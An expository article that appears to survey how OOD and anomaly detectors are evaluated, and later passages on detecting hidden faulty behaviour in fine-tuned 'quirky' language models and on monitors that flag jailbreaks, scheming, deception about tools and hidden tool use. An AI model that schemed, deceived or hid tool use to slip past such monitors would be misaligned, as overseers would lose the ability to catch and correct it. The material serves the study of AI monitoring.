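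πr / (πr + (1 − π)q).

A better score can't solve this problem while the threshold still rejects 5% of ID inputs, as it does for FPR95. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. But accepted inputs are less likely to be OOD when outliers are rarer. In the balanced test, 24% of the inputs the detector accepts are OOD, compared with 0.3% when outliers are one in a hundred.

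The balance of ID and OOD inputs in the test data can also exaggerate the difference between detectors. Liang and colleagues report a detection error that gives equal weight to wrongly rejected ID inputs and wrongly accepted OOD inputs. In their headline comparison, this error was 19.9% for softmax and 4.7% for ODIN. If outliers made up 1% of inputs, the same rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance would give overall errors of 5.3% and 5.0%. Accepting every input would give an error of 1%, though that would be a poor choice wherever a missed outlier does far more harm than a false alarm.

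Shafaei and colleagues state that their accuracies assume an even split between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and leave practitioners to adjust for how rare out-of-distribution inputs are and how much harm errors do. This adjustment needs no new experiment as long as the detector's rejection rates for the two kinds of input stay the same. The even split threatens external validity because an experimenter can measure both rates correctly and still badly overestimate how often alarms will be right in use. Reporting the rates at several thresholds would let readers make the adjustment for their own case.

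However, measuring very low false-alarm rates requires unusually clean ID data. If one input in a hundred is OOD and a detector catches 70% of outliers, it can reject only about 0.7% of ID inputs for half of its alarms to be right. The 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues identified make up 1.3% of ImageNet's test images. On the original labels, a perfect detector would therefore appear to have a false-alarm rate of at least 1.3%, nearly twice that limit.

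## How many datasets does a comparison of detectors need?

Even when every test set is sound, a comparison covers only a few of the datasets researchers could have chosen, and another selection might have produced a different winner. Image benchmarks contain too few datasets to measure this effect; Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their CIFAR-10 networks against six OOD collections. Tabular outlier detection, which looks for unusual rows in tables of data, has hundreds of public datasets, so researchers can draw many different benchmarks from them and see how often the results agree.

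### Seven algorithms on 690 tables

In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ran seven fast algorithms on 690 tables from the OddBench collection. The algorithms were k-nearest neighbours, local outlier factor, isolation forest, HBOS, PCA, CBLOF and SEAN. HBOS adds up how rare each value in a row is within its column. PCA scores a row by how it departs from the main directions in which the data vary, and CBLOF scores it by its distance from large clusters of rows. SEAN combines many simple models.

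They varied four choices: the datasets, the metric (AUROC or an alternative that puts more weight on whether alarms are right), the algorithms' settings and the random seed. For each choice they simulated 100 random options while holding the other three fixed. A benchmark normally contained 100 datasets drawn at random from the 690.

Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the resulting benchmarks. HBOS came first in one of 1,016, and CBLOF never did. A different benchmark could change which of the five stronger algorithms came first, which makes selective reporting possible, but it almost never put either of the weaker two first. The percentages depend on the mix of benchmarks that Klüttermann and colleagues simulated, so they don't estimate how often the wrong algorithm wins in published comparisons.

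To measure how much the rankings moved, they defined rank instability as

σ_rank = the mean, over algorithms, of the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank across benchmarks.

The rank here is an average over a benchmark's datasets, so it need not be a whole number. If an algorithm's average rank were 3.00 in half the benchmarks and 3.68 in the other half, the standard deviation of that rank would be 0.34, which is about the overall instability they found.

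A standard deviation of 0.34 is larger than the average gap between adjacent algorithms in the ranking. The overall average ranks ran from 3.37 for k-nearest neighbours to 4.88 for CBLOF, so adjacent algorithms were about 0.25 apart on average. If the ranks of two algorithms with that gap vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.34, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.48, and their order would reverse in about 30% of benchmarks. The best and worst algorithms would swap places in fewer than one in a thousand benchmarks.

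### Why about 200

The chance effects of which datasets were selected average out as more datasets are used. If an algorithm is equally likely to take any of the seven ranks on a given dataset, its rank has a standard deviation of 2, and its average over n independent datasets has a standard error of 2/√n. That is 0.40 for 25 datasets, 0.20 for 100 and 0.14 for 200.

Klüttermann and colleagues found that total instability fell to about 0.2 with 200 datasets and improved little beyond that, so they recommend using at least 200 where computing allows. At an instability of 0.2, two algorithms next to each other in the ranking and 0.25 ranks apart would still swap places in about 19% of benchmarks. So 200 datasets are enough to separate strong algorithms from weak ones, but often too few to order two strong ones.

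The improvement levels off because adding datasets removes only some kinds of variation. If poorly chosen settings worsen an algorithm's rank by 0.3 on every dataset, its average rank is 0.3 worse whether the benchmark has 20 datasets or 2,000. In the study, settings and the number of datasets had the largest effects, the metric had a smaller one, and seeds had a negligible one. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend testing several settings per algorithm, and using spare computing power for more varied datasets before more seeds.

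Seeds matter little here, partly because several of the algorithms involve no randomness once the data are fixed. Seed effects also average out across tables because each table gets its own fitted model, which makes the effects nearly independent. A random shift of one rank per table typically changes the average over 100 tables by 0.1 ranks.

Neither reason holds reliably for neural networks. In *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) trained neural detectors 20 times on each of five tables, using the same training and test data each time. One detector, DeepSVDD, trains a network to place normal rows close together and scores each row by its distance from their centre. On a table of thyroid patients, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies caught, was 13%,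 with a spread of 13 points between runs. The spread was only 2 points on one table of network traffic, so the variation also depends on the data. Local outlier factor gave identical results in every run on all three network-traffic tables.

In image benchmarks for post-hoc detectors, experimenters usually train one network and test it on every OOD dataset, so an unusual network affects all the results. Adding OOD datasets can't average that effect away, so the advice to prefer datasets over seeds doesn't apply to this design.

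### Two kinds of table

A larger benchmark gives a steadier average, but the average may combine datasets that favour different algorithms. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) compared 32 algorithms on 52 tabular datasets, which they described as the largest comparison of its kind at the time. Earlier studies had disagreed. One found isolation forest best on 19 datasets, another favoured local outlier factor on 11, and a third found no significant differences between 14 algorithms on 47 datasets.

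Bouman and colleagues averaged each algorithm's AUROC over a range of sensible settings, since a user without labelled anomalies could not tell which settings were best. Across all 52 tables, a version of k-nearest neighbours significantly outperformed 14 of the other algorithms. They found two clusters when they grouped the tables by which algorithms did well on them. They called 12 tables "local", because the anomalies seemed to lie in areas that were sparse only compared with their surroundings, and 40 "global", because the anomalies lay in areas sparse overall.

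Local outlier factor was among the worst algorithms over the whole collection but among the best on the local tables, which is an interaction between algorithm and type of data. Bouman and colleagues call this an example of Simpson's paradox, but strictly, that term describes a comparison that comes out the same way in every subgroup and reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Here, local outlier factor wins in one group and loses in the other.

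The same interaction makes the overall winner depend on the mix of local and global tables. Extended isolation forest, a variant of isolation forest, had an average AUROC of 82.4% on the global tables and about 60% on the local ones. Ordinary k-nearest neighbours averaged 77.4% on the global tables and 74.0% on the local ones. In this collection, 23% of the tables are local, and extended isolation forest leads by 0.7 points overall. The two would tie if about 27% were local, which would require replacing only two or three global tables with local ones.

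The clusters need the same caution as De la Jara and colleagues' sorting of datasets by level and sharpness, since a table counts as "local" partly because local algorithms do well on it. The labels do have some independent support, because earlier researchers had built one table to contain local anomalies and another to contain global ones, and each fell into the expected cluster.

### Would a repeated study agree?

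The 200-dataset recommendation concerns average ranks, but readers may have other questions, such as which detector comes first or whether a detector that needs little compute stays in the top half. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) proposes a measure of external validity that takes the question into account.

The first step is to divide the experimental choices into fixed and random factors. The conclusion should extend to new values of the random factors, which vary between experiments, but it applies only to the chosen values of the fixed ones. For example, a researcher might fix the type of network and the metric, and treat the dataset as random. Each experiment then uses one randomly chosen dataset and produces one ranking of the detectors, possibly with ties, so a study of n experiments is a collection of n rankings.

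The next step is to choose a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two results. The kernels below all have a maximum of 1, and each ignores differences that don't matter to the question it is used to answer. Suppose four detectors rank A, B, C, D on one dataset and B, A, C, D on another.

| Question | Kernel | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the winner the same? | Jaccard, top place only | 0 |
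| Is the whole order the same? | Mallows | 0.85 |
| Is detector D in the same place? | Borda | 1 |

The Jaccard kernel divides the number of detectors in both top groups by the number in at least one. The Mallows kernel falls exponentially with the number of pairs of detectors that the two rankings order differently. Here one pair out of six differs, so the similarity is e^(−1/6), or about 0.85, with the scaling Matteucci and Neumann use in their experiments. The Borda kernel uses only the number of detectors that a chosen detector matches or beats.

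A kernel for single rankings also gives a distance between whole studies, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity within the first study, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose detector A wins on 7 of 10 datasets in one study and 5 of 10 in a repetition, and detector B wins the rest. Under the top-place kernel, the average similarity is 0.58 within the first study, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them, so the squared distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

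Matteucci and Neumann define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions, each with n experiments, give results within a distance ε of each other. A researcher chooses ε and a required probability α, such as 95%, then looks for n*, the smallest n that reaches α.

### Working out a sufficient number

Let k̄ be the average similarity between the results of two independent experiments. For the kernels above, the expected squared distance between two studies of size n is 2(1 − k̄)/n. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a limit with probability at most its mean divided by that limit. The probability that the studies disagree by more than ε is therefore at most 2(1 − k̄)/(nε²). Requiring this to be no more than 1 − α gives

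n* ≤ 2(1 − k̄) / ((1 − α)ε²).

With k̄ = 0.7, α = 0.95 and ε² = 0.2, the numerator is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the denominator is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so n* is at most 60. Sixty datasets are therefore enough if the dataset is the only random factor. Fewer may also be enough, since this is only an upper bound and Matteucci and Neumann call it "rather loose".

A comparison of two detectors that never tie shows how loose it can be. Under the top-place kernel, an average similarity of 0.7 means one detector wins on about 82% of datasets. The usual normal approximation then suggests roughly a dozen datasets would be enough to meet the same standard.

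The standard is also fairly loose. With two detectors, ε² = 0.2 allows the share of wins to differ by up to 32 percentage points between the two studies. If A wins on 60% of datasets in one study and 40% in a repetition, the two would count as agreeing, even though a different detector wins in each. Even if the detectors are equally good, so that k̄ is 0.5, the bound is only 100 datasets. A study of that size has high external validity in this sense, but its reproducible finding is that neither detector wins consistently.

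Matteucci and Neumann prove that, as n grows, the distance within which a given percentage of repetitions fall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Researchers can therefore get a closer estimate of n* by running a small pilot, resampling its results to estimate this distance at several sizes, and extrapolating. If n* exceeds the number of experiments already run, they add another batch and estimate again.

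They tried the procedure on published results for 32 ways of turning categories, such as colours or job titles, into numbers. In a simulated study that added ten datasets at a time, the procedure stopped after 20, with an estimate that 13 were needed. With 30 or 40 datasets, the estimate was 12. When the question was which method came first, the median configuration needed about 15 datasets at the tolerance of ε² = 0.2 used above.

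These numbers are compatible with the recommendation of 200, because they apply to a less precise comparison of a different set of methods. If an algorithm's rank varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2, its average rank over 13 datasets has a standard error of 0.55, more than twice the typical gap between algorithms ranked next to each other in Klüttermann and colleagues' comparison. The number of datasets needed depends on the smallest difference that matters.

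High agreement can also occur when a test distinguishes poorly between methods. Matteucci and Neumann found language-model tasks on which external validity was close to 1 at any sample size, and noted that this can happen when most models fail most of the questions and so tie every time. Similarly, a set of OOD images so easy that every detector reaches 100% would produce repeatable but uninformative rankings.

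### From one benchmark to the whole population

How closely two studies' rankings agree is related to, but different from, how closely either one matches the ranking from testing every dataset in the population. *STRABLE* (2026) works out the connection for a benchmark of 108 tables that contain both text and numbers. The benchmark compares 445 pipelines on ordinary prediction, each combining a way of handling the text with a learning method. The same mathematics applies to detectors.

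Suppose one method leads another by an average of Δ over the population, and the lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of ν. With N independent datasets, the probability that the benchmark puts the two in the right order is approximately

Φ(√N × Δ/ν),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For this to be 95%, N must be about (1.645 × ν/Δ)². A lead of one AUROC point needs 11 datasets if it varies by 2 points, 68 if it varies by 5, and 271 if it varies by 10. Halving the lead quadruples the number.

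In De la Jara and colleagues' tests of vision-language models, maximum logit's average FPR95 over 16 datasets was 1.1 points lower than GL-MCM's. On the six datasets tabulated earlier, the difference between the two detectors had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, by the formula, it would take roughly 1,900 datasets to be 95% sure of ordering the two averages correctly. Six datasets give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation, but even if it were much smaller, 16 datasets would be far too few to establish a lead of 1.1 points.

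*STRABLE* measures how closely two whole rankings agree with Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs of ranked items that the two rankings put in a different order. Rankings from two separate halves of the benchmark, with 54 tables each, had an average τ of about 0.86, so they ordered about 7% of pairs differently. Extrapolating from smaller subsets gives a τ of about 0.90 between two benchmarks of 108 tables, and about 0.93 between one such benchmark and the whole population of tables.

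A benchmark agrees better with the population than with another benchmark because the population ranking has no sampling error. If each benchmark independently orders a pair of detectors correctly with probability p, it disagrees with the population with probability 1 − p, and two benchmarks disagree with each other with probability 2p(1 − p). The second probability is larger by a factor of 2p, which is close to 2 for pairs that are easy to order and close to 1 for near-ties. The factor averaged about 1.41 on these tables, so a 5% disagreement between benchmarks corresponds to about 3.5% disagreement with the population.

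A τ of 0.93 still leaves many pairs in the wrong order when many pipelines are compared. The 445 pipelines form 98,790 pairs, and 3.5% of them, about 3,500, are misordered. Many of the correctly ordered pairs combine a good pipeline with a poor one, which few people need a benchmark to tell apart.

Readers often care only about which method comes first. *STRABLE* proves that guaranteeing the right winner never takes more datasets than guaranteeing the full order, because a near-tie in the middle of the table doesn't matter. A method further behind can be harder to rule out than the runner-up if its gap to the leader varies more. In one of the paper's examples, the runner-up is 0.05 behind on average and another method is 0.20 behind, but the larger gap varies five times as much. Ruling out the weaker method takes about 56% more datasets because its ratio of average gap to variation is lower.

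### Counting OOD classes and ID datasets

A tabular dataset for outlier detection usually contains both normal and anomalous rows. An OOD experiment draws its ID and OOD data from separate datasets, so it has at least two sample sizes, the number of ID datasets and the number of OOD datasets. A result may need to generalise to new ID datasets, new OOD datasets or both.

Tajwar and colleagues' 16 pairs, for example, came from only three ID datasets. Suppose an experiment crosses a ID datasets with b OOD datasets, and that the lead of one detector over another varies with the ID dataset, the OOD dataset and the particular combination. If the three variances are v₁, v₂ and v₃, the average lead has a standard error of

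√(v₁/a + v₂/b + v₃/(ab)).

With three ID datasets, six OOD datasets and a standard deviation of 4 points for each source of variation, the standard error is 3.0 points. Treating the 18 pairs as independent would understate it as 1.6 points. Using 60 OOD datasets instead of six would lower the standard error only to 2.4 points, because there would still be only three ID datasets.

The classes in an OOD dataset are also a sample, which is easy to overlook. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images but only ten classes. If a detector's FPR95 varies between OOD classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, then its average over ten classes has a standard error of 6.3 points as an estimate for new classes of the same sort, however many images each class contains.

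*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to this structure. Ordinary cross-validation splits data into parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. If the images of an OOD class were spread across all the folds, a detector that trains on example outliers would see the test classes during training. The framework therefore spreads each ID class across all the folds but keeps each OOD class in a single fold.

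When classes belong to families, such as breeds within types of animal, some OOD classes are chosen from every family. A detector trained on spaniels and Labradors then has to flag both huskies and birds as OOD. If all the OOD classes came from distant families, the test would be too easy.

They tried the method with eight detectors and 11 ID-OOD pairs of image datasets. As a reference, they repeated the experiment on 100 random splits and recorded which pairs of detectors differed significantly, then ran cross-validation ten times. Depending on the metric and the significance level, cross-validation found a significant difference in an average of 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs for detector pairs that differed in the reference, and in 0.5 to 2.1 runs for pairs that did not. Cross-validation therefore reproduced most of the conclusions with much less computation.

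This tests whether two resampling methods, one needing much less computation than the other, agree on the same collections. Neither measures how the detectors would do on a twelfth pair, and any flaw in the original 11 affects both. For instance, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, and one of the OOD datasets, Tiny ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet, so its classes had already shaped the network's features. This was true in every fold and all 100 reference splits, so we can't tell from their agreement whether it affected the results.

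### Are the datasets random draws?

All these sample-size calculations treat datasets as independent random draws from a population. Klüttermann and colleagues drew their subsets at random from OddBench, so their figures measure how much two benchmarks taken from that collection would differ. A bank's transactions or a factory's sensor readings may come from a quite different population. Matteucci and Neumann state that their estimates extend to new datasets only if the available pool represents the population of interest.

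Benchmark builders usually collect the datasets they can get. *STRABLE* uses tables chosen by hand from 33 sources, mostly open-data providers, and requires each table to have at least 500 rows and two columns of text. Splitting this collection into random halves cannot reveal selection bias, because both halves share it. The estimated τ of 0.93 therefore measures agreement with a hypothetical population of tables collected in the same way.

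The same benchmark indicates how much that restriction could matter. The team ranked the pipelines separately on the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (τ ≈ 0.09). In a typical table, half of the text entries had 17 characters or fewer, and free text was the main type of text in only five tables. Someone with a database of long medical notes would therefore have little reason to trust the overall ranking. Adding a thousand more tables of short codes would make the average more precise, but it would still be unsuitable for that database.

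Within most of the eight application fields, however, the ranking differed from the overall ranking no more than it did in random subsets of the same size. Food was the clear exception, with a τ of 0.27 on six tables. Covering many subjects is therefore a poor substitute for varying the features of the data that affect which method works.

Results can also influence which datasets stay in a benchmark. Bouman and colleagues used tables from earlier studies, arguing that constructing their own would be somewhat arbitrary and might introduce bias. But they removed three tables on which nearly every algorithm performed close to chance, and swapped the normal and anomalous labels in two others where the algorithms tended to score normal samples as more anomalous than the anomalies. They gave reasons for both decisions, but the averages now describe tables on which at least some algorithms work,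 and a user with a new table can't know in advance whether it would have been removed or had its labels swapped.

It is also doubtful that the datasets are independent. Two tables in that study, Landsat and Satellite, each have 6,435 rows and 36 columns, and appear to contain the same satellite measurements with different classes labelled as anomalies. One fell into the local cluster and the other into the global one, so relabelling can create a different test, but the two tables are still not independent samples.

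Survey statisticians have a standard correction for related observations. If n datasets come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of r, the n datasets carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For 200 datasets in families of four with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 80 independent datasets.

Researchers could test the assumption more directly by holding out whole sources. They would rank the detectors on datasets from some institutions or collections, then check whether the ranking holds on datasets from the rest. The relevant sample size would then be the number of sources, which is very small for most OOD benchmarks.

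## Do anomaly detectors for language models work beyond the models and tasks they were tested on?

Besides holding out a whole source of data, researchers can develop detectors on one model and keep another for a final check. EleutherAI, an AI research group, did this in a series of experiments on language models. The series began with an average AUROC of 95%, but most of the later tests weakened that result.

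### Looking for unusual reasons

EleutherAI was studying mechanistic anomaly detection, or flagging cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the input and output look ordinary. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at how the model arrived at it.

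*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the task using a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally. Given a new input, the detector has to decide whether the model's output came from the same mechanisms as its outputs on those examples. The trusted set corresponds to the ID data in image experiments. Most of EleutherAI's detectors were ordinary outlier detectors applied to the model's internal activations instead of its inputs.

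Testing such a detector requires a model that sometimes works abnormally, and a record of when it does. EleutherAI's team made "quirky" models by fine-tuning language models on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. The faulty rule still gave the right answer to some questions. The team fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then checked whether they gave higher anomaly scores to hard questions with Bob in the prompt than to hard questions with Alice. The first study, published in December 2023, reported an average AUROC of 95%, and close to 99% on tasks where the models had become strongly quirky.

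### The name in the prompt

Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do that well by reacting to the unfamiliar name, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. The black frame around the cropped pictures in some image tests is a similar unintended cue.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a harder version with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer pick out the Bob-like names by their novelty alone.

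The extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. Johnston and colleagues tested this by using the same detector, Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data, on the same model, Mistral 7B, with and without the extra names. The headline averages, 95% for the best detector on the original version and 93.6% for the best on the new one, are not a fair comparison, because the second detector was a different one and could also use the unlabelled test data.

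EleutherAI found a similar drop with the first study's method. That method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to predict the model's answers, then looks for unusual predictions. The team had expected the names to have little effect on the method, since a good probe's predictions shouldn't depend on them.

Testing on new names removes only the simplest form of the cue. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on all 32 names, so the model had to learn which group each name belonged to, and a detector may be picking up that internal label. The best detector had an AUROC of 96.4% on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers, and still had 92.6% where they give the same answer. On modular addition, the best detector reached 99.9%, even though the paper lists it as a task on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour.

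This experiment can't show whether the detectors recognised only the names or detected a difference in processing, because each group of names always goes with one rule. Bob's rule may involve different processing even when it gives the right answer, and a mechanistic detector is supposed to detect that. One possible control would be a model that treats the two groups differently in some harmless way, such as answering in a different format. If detectors separated the groups just as well in that model, a high score would be little evidence that they had found faulty reasoning.

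### From Mistral to Llama

The team developed its detectors on Mistral and held back Llama 3.1 8B, which EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls a "validation model". They then fine-tuned Llama on the same tasks and ran the detectors on it. The table gives average AUROC from Johnston and colleagues' paper.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, activations | 93.6% | 79.1% |
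| Local outlier factor, activations | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, attribution | 82.7% | 63.9% |

Unlike the other detectors, quantum entropy also uses unlabelled test data. It gives extra weight to distance along the directions in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data. This suits the quirky tasks, where anomalies are common and all follow one rule. EleutherAI notes that it may help less if a system can go wrong in many different ways, each rare.

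The more mechanistic "attribution" detectors estimate how much the model's answer would change if the activity of part of the network were replaced by its average, and look for unusual patterns in those effects. They did slightly better than the same scores computed from activations on Mistral, but worse on Llama. Quantum entropy came first on both models, although its AUROC fell by 14.5 points when the model changed.

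The averages hide a sharp difference between tasks. This table shows the average over detectors and the best single result for each task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 92% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 88% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
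| Squaring | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Hemispheres | 80% | 95% | 52% | 58% |
| Inference between sentences | 74% | 96% | 53% | 56% |
| Science questions | 52% | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

On the five arithmetic tasks, the detectors' average rose slightly, from 90% on Mistral to 92% on Llama. On the other five tasks, it fell from 69% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The averages cover slightly different sets of detectors, but the best results follow the same pattern. Someone who tested only arithmetic would have concluded that the detectors transferred well from Mistral to Llama.

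### How many of the failures count?

In the hemispheres, inference and science tasks, Llama did not learn to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the test questions. There was therefore no faulty reasoning to find, and those three results are weak evidence of how well the detectors work. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded hemispheres and science for Llama, but their table of results by task includes both, so it is unclear whether the 79.1% average does too.

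Llama did learn Bob's rule on the two remaining tasks, city populations and sentiment, but detection on sentiment had already been difficult with Mistral. The population task is therefore the best evidence that detection failed because the model changed, as the best result fell from 99% on Mistral to 58% on Llama.

In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of the hard ones. Normal test prompts therefore differed from the trusted set in their answers as well as their difficulty, which could make them look anomalous. The science questions were almost as unbalanced, with over 99% "true" among the easy ones and over 99% "false" among the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how detectors would perform under this imbalance, which they call extreme and unintended. The imbalance can't fully explain why detectors failed on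 Llama, because they did well on Mistral despite it.

Chance differences between fine-tuning runs may also affect the results. The paper reports only one fine-tuned copy of each model per task, and in Szyc and colleagues' text experiment, one detector's AUROC varied by 36 points across eight copies of BERT. Fine-tuning a few more copies of each model on the population task would show whether the gap between Mistral and Llama is larger than the gap between two copies of Mistral.

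EleutherAI found that detectors' success across models, tasks and layers tracked the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. But calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so users can't rely on it to predict whether a detector will work. The team also tried the variance of the model's output logits, which doesn't require labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

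Several of the detectors gave nearly the same results, so testing all of them added little information. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. If one of these detectors fails on a new model, the others probably will too. Attribution methods were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. In EleutherAI's first tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 91% on attribution effects and 57% on activations when the task was inference between sentences. However, combining attribution effects with activations did not improve detection overall.

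Johnston and colleagues describe their experiments as exploratory and say that the inconsistent results make it hard to draw lessons for real uses. They say models trained on more text might be harder to monitor this way, but two models are too few to establish a trend. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The reference model isn't trained on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations should differ most on those. This method also depends on its trusted training data, since a harmless prompt unlike any in that data could produce a large difference too.

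### Altered images

EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images, which are altered to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. On a standard classifier's activations, the AUROC was around 80%, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, which is designed to resist such alterations, the detector did no better than chance, and an attribution method did slightly better.

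The robust classifier's activations may change less when an image is altered, which would leave less for the detector to find. The experiment can't confirm this because it tested only one classifier of each kind. But it does show that a detector's success on one classifier may depend on a weakness that another classifier lacks.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a short notice about the same work, describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques but omits the condition about the robust classifier. It does mention that the team had not tested whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

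### Keeping failures out of the training data

Quirky models have simple, artificial triggers. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that read an AI assistant's conversations and flag harmful behaviour, which is closer to practical use. These monitors are often safety classifiers, also called guard models, which estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The paper's benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), measures how well monitors catch kinds of failure they were not trained on.

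This is difficult to measure with existing safety classifiers, because they have had so much safety training that few known failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from general pre-trained models and using about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of this training set and used them as test sets. A language model then checked samples of the training data for each failure. It found matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the classifier's training conversations, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to mistakes by the checking model.

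They tested four kinds of OOD detector:

- An ensemble takes the highest score from five safety classifiers, in the hope that at least one reacts to an unfamiliar failure.
- Perplexity measures how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations.
- Mahalanobis distance compares the safety classifier's activations with those for safe training conversations.
- An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow general instructions, reports how uncertain it is about whether a conversation is acceptable.

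They added a weighted OOD score, based on either perplexity or Mahalanobis distance, to the classifier's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing the weight this way required no OOD examples, unlike the original tuning of ODIN.

The table shows recall, the share of harmful conversations a monitor flags, when its threshold is set so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The classifier is based on Gemma 2 9B.

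| Failure | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (requests worded to evade safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
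| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include familiar unsafe conversations, about 91% of which the classifier already catches. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The detectors help most with jailbreaks and scheming, and hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools.

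Part of the reason is how the detectors summarise a conversation. Perplexity is averaged over all the words, so one false sentence at the end of a long exchange about tools barely affects it. Mahalanobis distance relies on a network trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, which may discard other differences.

### Do the gains hold on other models?

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen2.5, another family of language models. These are the averages over the seven unfamiliar failures:

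| Base model | Classifier alone | With both detectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 |

Adding both detectors improved the average on all six models, which is better evidence than a result from a single model. The size of the gain was unusual only for Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every model size.

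Only the Qwen2.5 results support one of their main claims, that adding OOD detection to a small classifier helps more than making the classifier 20 times larger. In that family, the smallest model with both detectors beats the largest classifier alone, by 29.9% to 28.5%. In the Gemma 2 family, the largest classifier alone does better, by 32.9% to 27.4%.

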